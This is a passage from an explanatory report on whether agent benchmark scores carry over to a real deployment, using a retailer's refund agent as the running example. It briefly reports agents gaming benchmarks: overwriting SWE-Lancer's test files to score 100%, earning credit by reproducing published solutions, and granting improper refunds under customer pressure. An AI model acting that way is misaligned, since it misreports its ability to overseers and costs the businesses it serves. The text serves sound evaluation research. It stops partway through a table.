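# Does a Generic Agent Evaluation Hold in a Specific Deployment?

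## Agents, benchmark scores and the two kinds of validity

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, calling tools as it goes, together with the software that runs it. A tool is any function the model can call, such as a database lookup, a web search or a command that issues a refund. The software, called the harness, holds the prompts and tool descriptions, passes each tool's result back to the model, retries failed calls, stores any memory the agent has and applies the rules for stopping. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls this software the scaffold and uses "harness" for the machinery that runs and grades a test. A score measures the model and its software together, so for measurement purposes the same model in different software is a different agent.

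An agent benchmark consists of tasks, an environment where the agent attempts them, and a grader (a program, a model or a person) that decides whether each attempt succeeded. The result is usually a success rate, which leaderboards use to rank agents. Most well-known benchmarks are generic evaluations, meaning that their makers fixed the tasks and the grading without any one company's use in mind. A company buying an agent for a particular use can build a deployment-specific test from its own requests, tools and standards, but that takes time and money, while the generic score is free. How useful is the generic score to that company?

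### One task, from instruction to grade

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), one of the most widely used agent benchmarks, tests customer service agents in a simulated shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent receives a written policy and functions for reading and changing the shop's database. A second language model, the user simulator, plays the customer from a script the agent cannot see.

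In one task the simulator plays Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If the shop will do only one of these, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The agent must first identify her by email address, or by name and postcode. It then calls functions that fetch her account, the order and the prices of the alternatives. The policy allows returns and exchanges only on an order marked "delivered", and either request changes that mark, so the agent can't do both. It must work out the two savings ($54.04 for the return, $41.64 for the exchange), report them, get an explicit yes, and call the return function with the order number, the item and the payment method that will receive the refund. It has at most 30 actions to do all this.

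When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the end state that the task's writers marked as correct, and checks whether both dollar amounts appear in the agent's messages. The attempt earns one point if both checks pass and zero otherwise. The program checks only the outcome, so an agent that never asked the customer for confirmation could still earn the point, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge.

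The retail part has 115 such test tasks, according to *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for checking how well graders judge agents. The main score is the average over tasks. Yao and colleagues added a stricter measure, pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k independent attempts. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task has a pass^5 of 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Later versions kept the basic design. In τ²-bench, the 2025 successor, a retail task still counts as a success only if the database is correct and the customer got the information they needed, according to *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026).

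### A retailer with a refund queue

Suppose an online retailer wants an agent to handle its refund requests. Its staff pick the agent at the top of a public leaderboard such as Princeton's *TAU-bench Retail*, which lists each entry's rank, agent, model, accuracy and the cost of running all the tasks.

This is a reasonable way to start. The announcement of Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the March 2026 version, describes the benchmark as the de facto standard for researchers, model builders and enterprises. (Sierra makes the benchmark and also sells customer-service agents.) The maintainers of Terminal-Bench (2025), a benchmark for command-line work, likewise write that their leaderboard can help users see which agent may be worth adopting. The retail tasks also resemble the retailer's own work. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes them as approximating real service operations such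 as returns, exchanges and cancellations. This resemblance gives the retailer some reason to expect the result to carry over, but it doesn't establish how much of the result will, or which part.

### Construct, external and predictive validity

Psychologists studied this problem long before agents existed. They distinguished several ways a test result can mislead, two of which matter most for the retailer.

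A test has construct validity if it measures the ability or property that its makers say it measures. The retailer takes the score as a measure of skill at resolving customers' requests under a policy, but it may also reflect practice with this particular simulated shop, or skill at handling the way a language model plays a customer. Meehl and Challman first formulated the idea on a committee of the American Psychological Association that sat from 1950 to 1954, and the term came from that committee. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) then gave the standard account in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They define a construct as a postulated attribute, such as anxiety proneness, that is assumed to show up in test performance. The question of construct validity arises when no single observable outcome defines the attribute. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply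 the idea to language models. They treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for some phenomenon, well or badly. They reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

External validity is whether a result found in one setting holds in another. The top agent may truly be good at handling returns in the simulated shop and still do badly at the retailer, for example because the real order system times out and the simulated one never did. Campbell drew the distinction in 1957. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley (1963) asked to which populations, settings, treatments and measures an effect generalises. They were thinking of classroom experiments and the effects of teaching methods, but the same question applies to a success rate or ranking from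 a benchmark. They also thought the question could never be completely answered, which seems right for benchmarks too.

Predictive validity is how well test results forecast a later outcome. Cronbach and Meehl describe measuring it directly by giving the test, later obtaining an independent measure of the outcome, and computing the correlation between the two. In their example, an employer has no interest in whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but finds that a block test predicts something he does care about. The retailer could run several agents with known benchmark scores, each on a share of the live refund queue for a month, and correlate the scores with the proportion of refunds that staff later judged correct. A retailer choosing its first agent doesn't have several agents or a month of real customers to test them on, so it has to argue from construct and external validity instead.

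### From test items to a purchase

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) break that argument into steps. Each step has the general form M(F) ∧ A → I, where the measured performance M of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, supports an inference I. Each step adds its own assumptions, and they compare the argument to a bridge whose spans must all hold, an image they take from the measurement theorist Michael Kane. They developed the scheme for benchmarks that compare a prediction with a correct label, such as the image test ImageNet. It fits agents well enough if "error rate" is read as "failure rate", though an agent's result also depends on a conversation partner and an environment, which are absent when a model labels a fixed image.

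The chain starts with generalization from the test items to similar items. The score is p̂ = (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n, where sᵢ is 1 if the agent succeeds at task i and 0 if it fails. It estimates the expected success rate p over the population the tasks came from. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together are sufficient for this generalization: the test data are independent of the model, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them.

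For the retailer, all three are open to doubt. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* describes a method, APIGen-MT, that generates training conversations inside the benchmark's own retail and airline environments. An agent trained on those conversations has practised in the test environment, even if on other tasks. The benchmark's tasks were also written by people, not drawn at random from real requests, so the population behind p is something like "further tasks these writers might have written". The sample is also small enough that a lead of three or four points at the top of the table may be noise. Sierra reported in March 2026 that text agents with reasoning reached about 85%. On 115 tasks, a score of 85% has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15/115), about 3.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about 6.5 points either way. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or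 statistical tests in only 16.0% of the benchmark articles they reviewed.

Extrapolating from the test to other settings requires performance to stay stable across related tasks, data and metrics, and it often doesn't. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how a team rebuilt ImageNet using the original procedure and found that models did 11% to 14% worse on the new images, though their ranking held. Sierra's figures for voice agents are closer to the retailer's case. The agents succeeded at 31–51% of tasks on clean audio, and at 26–38% with background noise, accents and interruptions. Newer models will have changed those figures, but the comparison is informative because it used the same agents under both sets of conditions. Sierra also built a banking test in which the agent must find the rules in 698 documents. The best model at the time succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, and on 40% when it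 received exactly the documents it needed. The banking tasks may be harder, so the gap from 85% does not isolate the effect of a large document store. The result is still a warning for a retailer whose refund rules are scattered over hundreds of help articles.

The next step, conceptualization, goes from the score to the named ability. It requires the task to capture the essentials of the ability, the items to represent its main classes, and the metric to reflect doing it well. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that this step relies mostly on conceptual argument, whereas extrapolation relies on data. Database states are limited evidence that an agent is "good at customer service". *τ²-Bench* (2025) lists as a limitation that it does not model the gap between an expert and a novice, which most customer support involves. An agent could pass every retail task and still be very bad at explaining to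 a confused customer why the refund is smaller than the price.

The retailer wants good refunds in one shop, not a verdict on customer service in general, so it could skip this step and the named ability if it had direct evidence from its own queue. Without that evidence, it infers from the agent's benchmark performance that the agent is good at this kind of work, and therefore that it will do well in the shop. Cronbach and Meehl saw practical testers in the same position, because they had to rely on fairly general constructs to predict behaviour in new situations.

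The last step is the decision, and even a sound interpretation of a score does not by itself justify a rule such as "buy the top scorer". Freiesleben and Zezulka, following Kane, ask that the rule reflect the costs and benefits of acting on it, treat subgroups fairly and have no bad systemic effects. The benchmark gives zero both to an agent that wrongly pays out $400 and to one that needlessly passes the customer to a human, but the retailer would much prefer the needless transfer. The agent might also serve customers less well when they write in a second language. Once customers discover a phrase that gets refunds out of the agent, they will share it.

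### Three claims a buyer may draw from a score

A retailer could use a benchmark score in a purchasing memo to support three different claims: that the agent will succeed at that rate in the retailer's own deployment, that it will beat its rival there, or that it is safe to use there. None of these claims implies the others, and the retailer needs different evidence for each.

The claim about the rate is fragile because the rate will shift if the retailer's requests are harder or easier than the test's. The natural way to check it is to run the agent on a sample of the retailer's own requests, with the retailer's tools, and grade the results by the retailer's standard. Failing that, measured gaps between benchmark and deployment results in similar businesses would help.

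The claim about the rival can still hold after a large drop in the rate, provided the rate drops by about as much for both agents. The relevant evidence is how the two compare across several settings, preferably including one close to the retailer's. In the image-classification results, rankings held up better than absolute scores, though that alone does not show the same is true for agents.

Safety needs a separate count of harmful acts. Kirgis and colleagues took 13 airline tasks from τ-bench in which the simulated customer presses for an exception to policy, and used a language model as a judge to find the cases where the agent gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal pass^5 scores, yet GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. Thirteen tasks are too few to estimate that ratio reliably, and both models are now old.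 But for an agent that hands out money, such a difference matters more than several points of accuracy, and the leaderboard doesn't report it. A small test also can't rule out rare failures, even when it finds none. If an agent makes no improper refund in 115 independent cases, the true rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as about 3/115, or one in 40.

### What can differ between the test and the deployment

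The deployment context is everything about where the agent is used that affects whether it succeeds. For the retailer, it has six parts, and the test has a fixed version of each.

| Part | In the retail test | At the retailer (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 115 written tasks on cancellations, changes, returns and exchanges | Lost parcels, third-party sellers, gifts without a receipt |
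| Tools and harness | A few reliable functions over a small database, with a simple agent loop | An old order system, a payment provider and the vendor's own software |
| Operating limits | 30 actions per task | A cap on cost and on the customer's waiting time |
| Users | A language model following a script | People who misremember order numbers, send photographs and argue |
| Workflow | The agent works alone, and a transfer to a human ends the task | Staff approve large refunds and take over difficult cases |
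| Standard of success | The right database state and the required information | The right refund, under the rules, with no second complaint |

Some seemingly minor differences between test and deployment conditions matter. In September 2025, Terminal-Bench's maintainers took a leading entry off their leaderboard until its developers had rerun it under the specified time limits, because scores obtained under different limits are not comparable. For the same reason, a retailer that allows an agent less time than the test did cannot assume that any of the published scores apply to its deployment. The mix of requests also matters, because the same agent can look excellent or mediocre depending on how many requests are hard. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* observes that many service requests are simple, but a meaningful share is hard because the customer's goals depend on one another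 or come with fallback conditions.

The retailer can fill in most of the table from documents before it runs anything, but the rows for requests and users need records of real conversations. It makes sense to start with the last row, because if the test and the retailer count different things as success, the score won't measure what the retailer wants it to, even if the other five rows match.

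## Check what the generic test counts as success

A benchmark's grader can mislead the retailer in two ways. It can return the wrong verdict under the benchmark's own rules, passing an agent that didn't do the task or failing one that did. Or it can apply the rules correctly when they omit something the retailer cares about. It makes sense to look for wrong verdicts first, because if they are frequent, the score doesn't measure even what the benchmark's makers intended, and there is little point in asking whether it applies to the retailer.

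### How benchmark makers define success

Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks gives the broadest picture of how carefully benchmark makers handle this. They started from 46,114 papers at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, a language model narrowed those to 522, and 29 experts picked the final 445. The experts recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks it used to measure that, how its makers scored the answers and what they concluded.

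Most papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. For scoring, 81.3% relied at least partly on an exact match with a reference answer, while 17.1% used a language model as judge and 13.0% used human ratings. Only 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, the comparison a buyer would most like to see. These shares are approximate because two experts coding the same paper agreed only moderately (a mean kappa of 0.524, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review covers all kinds of language-model benchmarks, not just those for agents, and excludes benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

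Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark makers:

- define the phenomenon;
- measure only that phenomenon;
- choose representative tasks;
- acknowledge the limits of reused data;
- prepare for test items leaking into training data;
- compare models statistically;
- analyse the errors;
- justify the claim to construct validity.

A buyer can analyze the errors even when the test's makers did not. If agents mostly fail because they format answers wrongly, the score is weak evidence of how well they handle refunds.

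### Passing without doing the task

Testing agents raises problems that question-and-answer tests don't have, because agents act in an environment and leave behind a changed database, a file or a piece of code. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for such tests, which separates task validity from outcome validity. A benchmark has task validity when an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the task targets. It has outcome validity when a positive verdict means the agent succeeded. Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven. All ten had shortcomings in how their makers reported results.

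τ-bench provides their most striking example. In 38% of its airline tasks the customer wants something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, applies the rule and refuses, which leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returns an empty reply also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes too. This do-nothing agent scored 38%, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o at 35%. In the retail part only 6% of tasks are of this kind, about seven of the 115, so the problem barely affects a retail score of 85%. But those are the tasks where the agent has to say no, and a pass on one of them is weak evidence that it said no properly.

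Faults in a benchmark can make scores too high or too low. In SWE-Lancer, a coding benchmark, an agent could overwrite the files containing the tests and score 100% without solving anything. In OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop software, changes to websites after the makers wrote the tasks broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks and lowered one leading agent's score on the browser section by 28 percentage points. Maintainers may have fixed these faults since 2025, but shortcuts remain a problem. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), Shao, Chen and colleagues audited runs from 15 agent benchmarks and found agents earning credit in ways the makers had not intended, such as reproducing a published solution.

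A buyer could easily copy two of the checklist's items. The first is to examine outliers, because a task that every strong agent fails may be impossible, and one that only weak agents pass may contain a shortcut. The second is to run a reference solution through the grader and confirm that it passes. This check can miss an error shared by the program that generates the reference answer and the program that replays it, because the two results will match even though both are wrong. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026), an audit of benchmarks in which agents apply written policies, identifies some errors of this kind.

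### Wrong verdicts in the customer-service tests

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends τ-bench partly because it grades by comparing a database with a target state, which gives unambiguous criteria for success. The program will always grade the same end state the same way, but the grade can be wrong if the target state is wrong.

Kirgis and colleagues checked this for the airline part of τ-bench by reading the records of 13 agents' runs. They looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and for tasks that the more capable agents failed relatively more often. Language models then judged whether each attempt deserved to pass, without seeing the official result, and the researchers checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had a reference answer that conflicted with the policy given to the agent, eight had ambiguous instructions for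 the simulated customer, and eight had database or grading errors.

Removing the faulty tasks raised the average pass^5, the chance of succeeding five times out of five, from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies a pass^5 of under 2% on the 25 faulty tasks. Some of the rise was inevitable, because Kirgis and colleagues looked for faults among the tasks agents failed. But the hand checks make it hard to argue that the removed tasks were merely difficult.

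Grading seems to be more accurate on the retail tasks. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026), three experts reviewed complete records of 496 attempts across four tool-use benchmarks and disagreed with 92 official verdicts, or 18.5%. On τ²-Bench Retail, where the agent ran on the model Kimi K2.6, they disagreed with 11 of 112 verdicts. Eight were false failures (the agent succeeded but the grader failed it) and three were false passes. Correcting them all would raise the agent's score by five tasks, or about 4.5 percentage points.

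The benchmark can be too lenient as well as too strict. In one false pass, the customer asked to return two orders, and the agent handed the conversation to a human without calling the return function. The agent passed because the task's target was an unchanged database, but a retailer would count two unprocessed returns.

In Vaghasiya and colleagues' main example of a false failure, a customer cancels two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answers $708, but the grader fails the attempt because it searches the reply for "1628", a total that includes the cancelled flights. They file this example under retail even though it concerns flights, which casts some doubt on their retail count.

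Using a language model as the judge instead of a program does not solve the problem. The highest error rate in the same audit, 30.5%, was on LiveMCPBench, where a language model grades each task and writes new grading criteria for it on every run. Scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% across 23 runs of an identical setup, though some of that spread comes from the agent behaving differently each time. Vaghasiya and colleagues propose their own benchmark as a remedy, so they have some interest in finding fault with others, but readers can easily check the examples they print.

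A separate audit suggests that the rate of wrong verdicts depends heavily on how a benchmark checks its results. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five web and desktop benchmarks had recorded as failures, and judged 15.3% of those verdicts wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In two-thirds of the wrong verdicts the agent had succeeded, and in the rest the task was broken. WebArena, which matches answers and page contents, was wrong on 5 of its 23 failures. WorkArena, which checks specific records and fields in a business system, was wrong on none of its 24. A refund is also a record in a business system, so a retailer should be able to grade most of its own outcomes the way WorkArena does. The audit covered only failures, so it doesn't measure how many passes were undeserved.

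### Tools that report work they did not do

All these audits assume that the simulated tools work. If a function in the test environment returns "refund issued" without issuing a refund, a grader that relies on the message will pass the attempt, and rerunning the test won't reveal the problem.

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested this assumption on 34 tools in four benchmarks. For each tool, they turned the description the agent reads into a list of conditions, such as "the line must be active", and compared them with what the code did. They confirmed seven defects in tools and one in a grader.

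The clearest case is MedAgentBench, which tests agents on a simulated system of patient records. When an agent sends a request to add something to a record, the software checks that the request is well formed and replies "POST request accepted and executed successfully", but doesn't change the record. The MedAgentBench paper describes this deliberate simplification, but the agent's instructions don't mention it. The grader looks for the success message in the conversation and examines the contents of the request. None of the graders for the 150 tasks that involve an action reads the new record back.

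The published action success rates for 12 models, which range from 0% to 71.33%, therefore show how often an agent composed the right request, which is a useful skill to measure. But a hospital would naturally read "action success" as the share of orders that reached the patient's record, which the benchmark doesn't measure. In the benchmark, an agent that checked the record after sending an order wouldn't find the order there and might reasonably send it again.

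Bellibatlu and colleagues also found two defects in τ²-bench. In the telecom part, the description of the function that adds mobile data requires the line to be active, but the check is disabled in the code, so an agent can add data to a suspended line and bill the customer $80 for it. To test whether the grader would penalize this, they took 1,120 tasks whose reference solutions use this function and added steps that suspended the line beforehand and resumed it afterwards. The grader gave full marks to all 1,120 attempts. When they repaired the function so that it refused to add data to a suspended line, the grader failed all 1,120. The second defect is in the airline part, where cancelling a reservation does not free the seats.

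Bellibatlu and colleagues stress that their findings show only that such defects exist. None of the reference solutions they replayed triggers either τ²-bench defect, and nobody knows how often a real agent would. They confirmed no defect in the retail tools they audited, but this is only mildly reassuring for the retailer because their checker missed most of the faults they planted to test it.

### Broken tasks in coding benchmarks

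Serious faults can remain in a popular test for a long time, even in coding benchmarks, which have had more scrutiny than any others. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues (bug reports or requests for changes) from open-source projects. The agent receives an issue and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. The grader then runs two sets of tests, one for behaviour the patch should fix and one for behaviour it should leave intact.

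In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were flawed, which it considered relatively low. In February 2026 OpenAI argued that design faults and leaked test items had made the benchmark uninformative about the best models, as Baker (2026) recounts in *Passing tests are not enough*. OpenAI recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too.

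OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit. An automated filter examined all 731 public tasks, along with their tests and agents' attempts at them, and flagged 286 tasks. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents investigated each flagged task inside its code repository and a researcher made the final judgement, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

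It sorts the faults into four kinds. Some tests require details that aren't in the instructions, such as a particular implementation. Some instructions omit whole requirements that the hidden tests enforce, and others point towards the wrong behaviour. Finally, some tests check too little, so an incomplete fix passes. The two reviews differed most on this last kind, which the engineers chose as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks and the agent-assisted review in 4.1%. AI agents may therefore be worse at noticing an undeserved pass than an undeserved failure, which matters to anyone using them to audit a benchmark.

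The best models' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, only 70% are sound, so at least ten points of that 80.3% must come from broken tasks. On some of these, the tests presumably pass incomplete work. On others, the model may have guessed or already known what the hidden tests required. A software team therefore can't read 80.3% as the share of well-specified problems that the agent solves.

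### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

A project's maintainers, the people responsible for its code, might refuse a patch even if the tests are sound and the patch fixes the bug. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how often this happens in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, and maintainers merge it if they accept it. The study is the most direct evidence available on how far a benchmark's standard of success can differ from that of the people who use the work.

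METR recruited four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest). They reviewed 296 pull requests written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. The maintainers worked in GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written the code. They either accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a reason.

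The main analysis covers patches that passed the benchmark's tests and assumes the maintainers would have rejected every patch that failed. That assumption could be wrong, so METR also had the maintainers review 31 failed patches, which covered 27 issues. The tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of those issues.

Maintainers also disagree with one another and with their own earlier decisions. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of them, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% acceptance rate would therefore get an adjusted score of 50%.

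After this adjustment, the benchmark's scores averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these gaps imply that, on average across the five models, about 58% of patches passed the tests and maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment.

The adjusted gap is the better estimate of how much worse the models' patches were than the benchmark suggests, because it corrects for the strictness that reviewers also apply to human patches. The raw gap is more useful to a software team planning its reviewers' time, because its own reviewers will also reject some good patches. However, some reviewers in the study may have recognised the human patches, which were already part of the projects. If that made them more lenient, the 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large.

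The maintainers' reasons fell into three main groups:

- **Code quality.** The patch worked but was verbose, or ignored the project's conventions.
- **Damage elsewhere.** The patch fixed the issue and broke other code.
- **Core functionality.** The patch did not resolve the issue, although it passed the tests.

The last group consists of false passes, so some of METR's gap comes from tests that check too little. In the code-quality group, the grader applied its rules correctly, but the maintainers had further requirements. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the acceptance rate hardly changed, but many patches went from failing the tests to failing only on quality. That shift would help a team that already tidies up code by hand, but would make almost no difference to one that wants to merge patches unedited.

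The adjusted gap also varied by project, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. With only one or two maintainers per project, it's hard to tell whether these differences reflect the projects' standards or how strict the individual maintainers were. But the spread is a good reason not to subtract a standard 24 points from every coding score.

METR thinks that better prompting could fix many of the problems with the models' patches, and does not claim that the models lack the ability to write acceptable ones. The study is not a fair comparison between models and human developers, because each model had one attempt with no feedback, whereas a developer would normally revise the patch after a review. METR also does not say that benchmarks are useless for comparing models. It found that maintainers' acceptance rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores,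 but it calls the evidence weak, and the difference is not statistically significant when the sample includes only the models that were the best of their time.

The reviews were also somewhat artificial. The issues were old, and the maintainers lacked the automatic checks that normally run on each pull request. METR told them to ignore missing tests, which favored the models. The study covers one benchmark and one harness, and the newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Later models may well do better.

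Nobody appears to have repeated the study with newer models, but three papers from 2026 bear on the same question. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turns requirements that maintainers raised in real code reviews into automated tests. Many repairs that pass the functional tests violate these requirements. For example, a patch might add the requested feature to the Pydantic library but break compatibility. The requirements are fixed in advance, so a reviewer's mood can't explain the violations.

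The other two papers study real projects. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) reports that developers merged 73.5% of the agent-written pull requests in its sample, far above METR's acceptance rates. The two figures are not really comparable, because refactoring only reorganises code without changing what it does, and because in practice people can choose which jobs to give an agent and ask for revisions. Many of the merged changes also introduced new code-quality warnings.

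*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines whether merged changes had their intended effect. Of 30 merged fixes meant to make software faster, 18 did, and nine brought no significant gain or made it slower. For a team that wants mergeable code, a maintainer's acceptance is a better standard than passing the tests, but it is still a proxy for whether the code works well. A supervisor's approval of a refund is likewise a proxy for whether the refund was correct.

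### Write down the local standard

The retailer therefore needs to state what it would accept as success before it looks at any more scores. Besides the benchmark's checks of the database and the required information, it might expect the agent to get the customer's agreement before acting, give a reason the customer can follow, and leave no cause for a second complaint. Some attempts that pass the benchmark will not meet these added conditions.

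The benchmark can also be stricter than the retailer. It counts a needless transfer to a human as a failure, but a retailer with staff on hand may accept one. The retailer should also decide whose judgment determines success, because a policy specialist, a supervisor and a customer could each judge the same conversation differently. Customers may be unhappy with a conversation that received full marks from automatic scoring.

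### Regrade a sample of attempts

Once the retailer has written down a standard, it can check the grader directly. This requires complete records of individual attempts, including the policy, every message, every tool result and the official verdict. Some leaderboards, such as those for SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, now publish such records. If none are available, the retailer can produce them by running the agent on the benchmark, since τ-bench is open source. It should also run an agent that does nothing, to find the score an agent can get without doing any work.

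It should then draw separate random samples of passed and failed attempts, so that it can find both wrong passes and wrong failures. Two people who know the refund policy should grade each attempt without seeing the official verdict or each other's grades. They should record whether the agent did what the benchmark's task required and whether the retailer would have accepted the result. If their answer to the first question differs from the grader's verdict, the benchmark has an error. If only their answer to the second differs, the retailer has a different standard.

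Suppose the agent passes 98 of the 115 retail tasks, a score of 85%. The experts regrade 50 of the passes and all 17 failures, with these invented results:

| Attempts regraded | Official verdict wrong by the benchmark's rules | Official verdict wrong by the retailer's standard |
|---|---|---|
| 50 passes | 2 false passes | 9 false passes |
| 17 failures | 3 false failures | 4 false failures |

To correct the score, the retailer scales the 98 passes by the share of sampled passes that the experts upheld, then adds the failures they overturned. This gives (98 × 48/50 + 3)/115, or 84%, under the benchmark's own rules, so the official score was about right. It gives (98 × 41/50 + 4)/115, or 73%, under the retailer's standard. Because the sample is small, nine false passes in 50 is compatible with a true rate from 10% to 31%, which puts the corrected score between about 62% and 80%. Even that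 range applies only to the benchmark's requests, tools and simulated customers, so it is not yet a forecast for the refund queue.

The experts working with Vaghasiya and colleagues spent 89 hours on 496 attempts, or 10.8 minutes per attempt. At that rate, the 67 attempts would take only about 12 hours, or perhaps somewhat longer with two questions to answer.

People can do this fairly consistently if the questions are simple. In *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a data-engineering benchmark, annotators agreed very well on whether the agent or the benchmark caused a failure (a kappa of 0.851) and less well on which of 14 categories the exact cause fell into (0.755). The retailer can also use METR's idea and slip some refund conversations that its own staff handled well into the set the experts review. If the experts reject a third of those, they are applying a stricter standard than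 the business does in practice, and the retailer needs to allow for that when it interprets their verdicts on the agent.

AI tools can help extend the search to more attempts. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) presents one that looks for defects in a benchmark's instructions and reference programs, and then in agents' runs. A run that gives a correct answer in an unexpected form may reveal a check that is too strict. An expert still needs to confirm the tool's findings. Kirgis and colleagues advise testing any such automatic labels against human ones, on attempts that were not used to write the labelling model's instructions. Attempts that the retailer picked because they looked suspicious are good for finding faults, but it should keep them out of the random sample because they would exaggerate the error rate.

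The experts should also note the reason for each rejection, including any case where the harness rather than the model earned the pass. If most of the nine rejected passes share one cause, such as a refund issued before the customer agreed to it, the retailer can write a check for that cause and apply it to the records of every agent it is considering. The resulting scores would be closer to the retailer's own standard, without rerunning any agent.

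## Compare the test's tasks with the requests the agent will receive

After checking the grading, the retailer can compare its requests with the benchmark's tasks. The requests may be of the same kinds but in different proportions, for example with more simple returns and fewer exchanges. Or they may include kinds for which the benchmark has no tasks, such as claims for parcels that never arrived. To find out how they differ, the retailer has to describe the requests and the tasks in the same terms.

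### Sample and label both sets

The retailer could start with a random sample of 200 recent requests from every channel the agent will cover. It should draw the sample before removing anything that looks hard to test. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) built a benchmark from developers' requests to a coding assistant at Meta, and left out requests to explain code or write documentation because running tests can't check the answers. That is a sensible way to build a test, but a count taken after that step would include no requests for explanations, even though developers make them.

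Two people who know the work then label each request by what the customer wants done, how difficult the request is, and what information it supplies. They can measure difficulty by counting the distinct steps a correct solution needs. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, prefer steps to completion time because time also depends on the worker's ability. The labelers also note whether the message includes the order number, the item, the reason and the outcome the customer wants. They label the benchmark's 115 retail tasks by the same rules, using the simulated customers' scripts, and compare the share of requests and of tasks that have each label.

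In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) compared 1,531 tasks pooled from three versions of SWE-bench with requests from 14,603 coding-agent sessions collected in June and July 2026. Bug fixing made up 67.4% of the benchmark tasks but only 13.8% of the real requests that had a task label. The second figure is rough because nearly half the real requests had no label, but the gap is too wide for labelling to explain.

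A sample of 200 is enough to find differences of that size. If 30% of the sampled requests are of one kind, the 95% margin of error is about six points either way. Rare kinds are easier to miss, and one that makes up 1% of the queue has a 13% chance of not appearing in the sample at all.

### Real coding requests contain less information

Requests of the same kind can differ in how much information they give the agent. *RealSWE*, by Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), is the most careful study of this difference. Its real requests come from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset by Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) of almost 18,000 sessions between developers and coding agents. The developers work on public projects and chose to install a tool that logs their sessions, so they are early adopters and may not be typical.

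Kim and colleagues took the first request from each of the 5,851 sessions in an earlier snapshot and kept the 1,589 that asked the agent to debug or to create new code. More than half of these were not the user's own words. Some were plans that an agent had written, and others were text that a tool had inserted. Removing them left 718 requests, which Kim and colleagues compared with 1,229 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. The retailer's logs could easily have the same problem, since web forms and email systems add their own text.

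A language model then labelled the information in each request. For a bug report, the categories were the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce the bug, the software environment and other context. For a feature request, they were the feature wanted, the motivation for it and other context.

| Information in the request | Real requests | Benchmark tasks |
|---|---|---|
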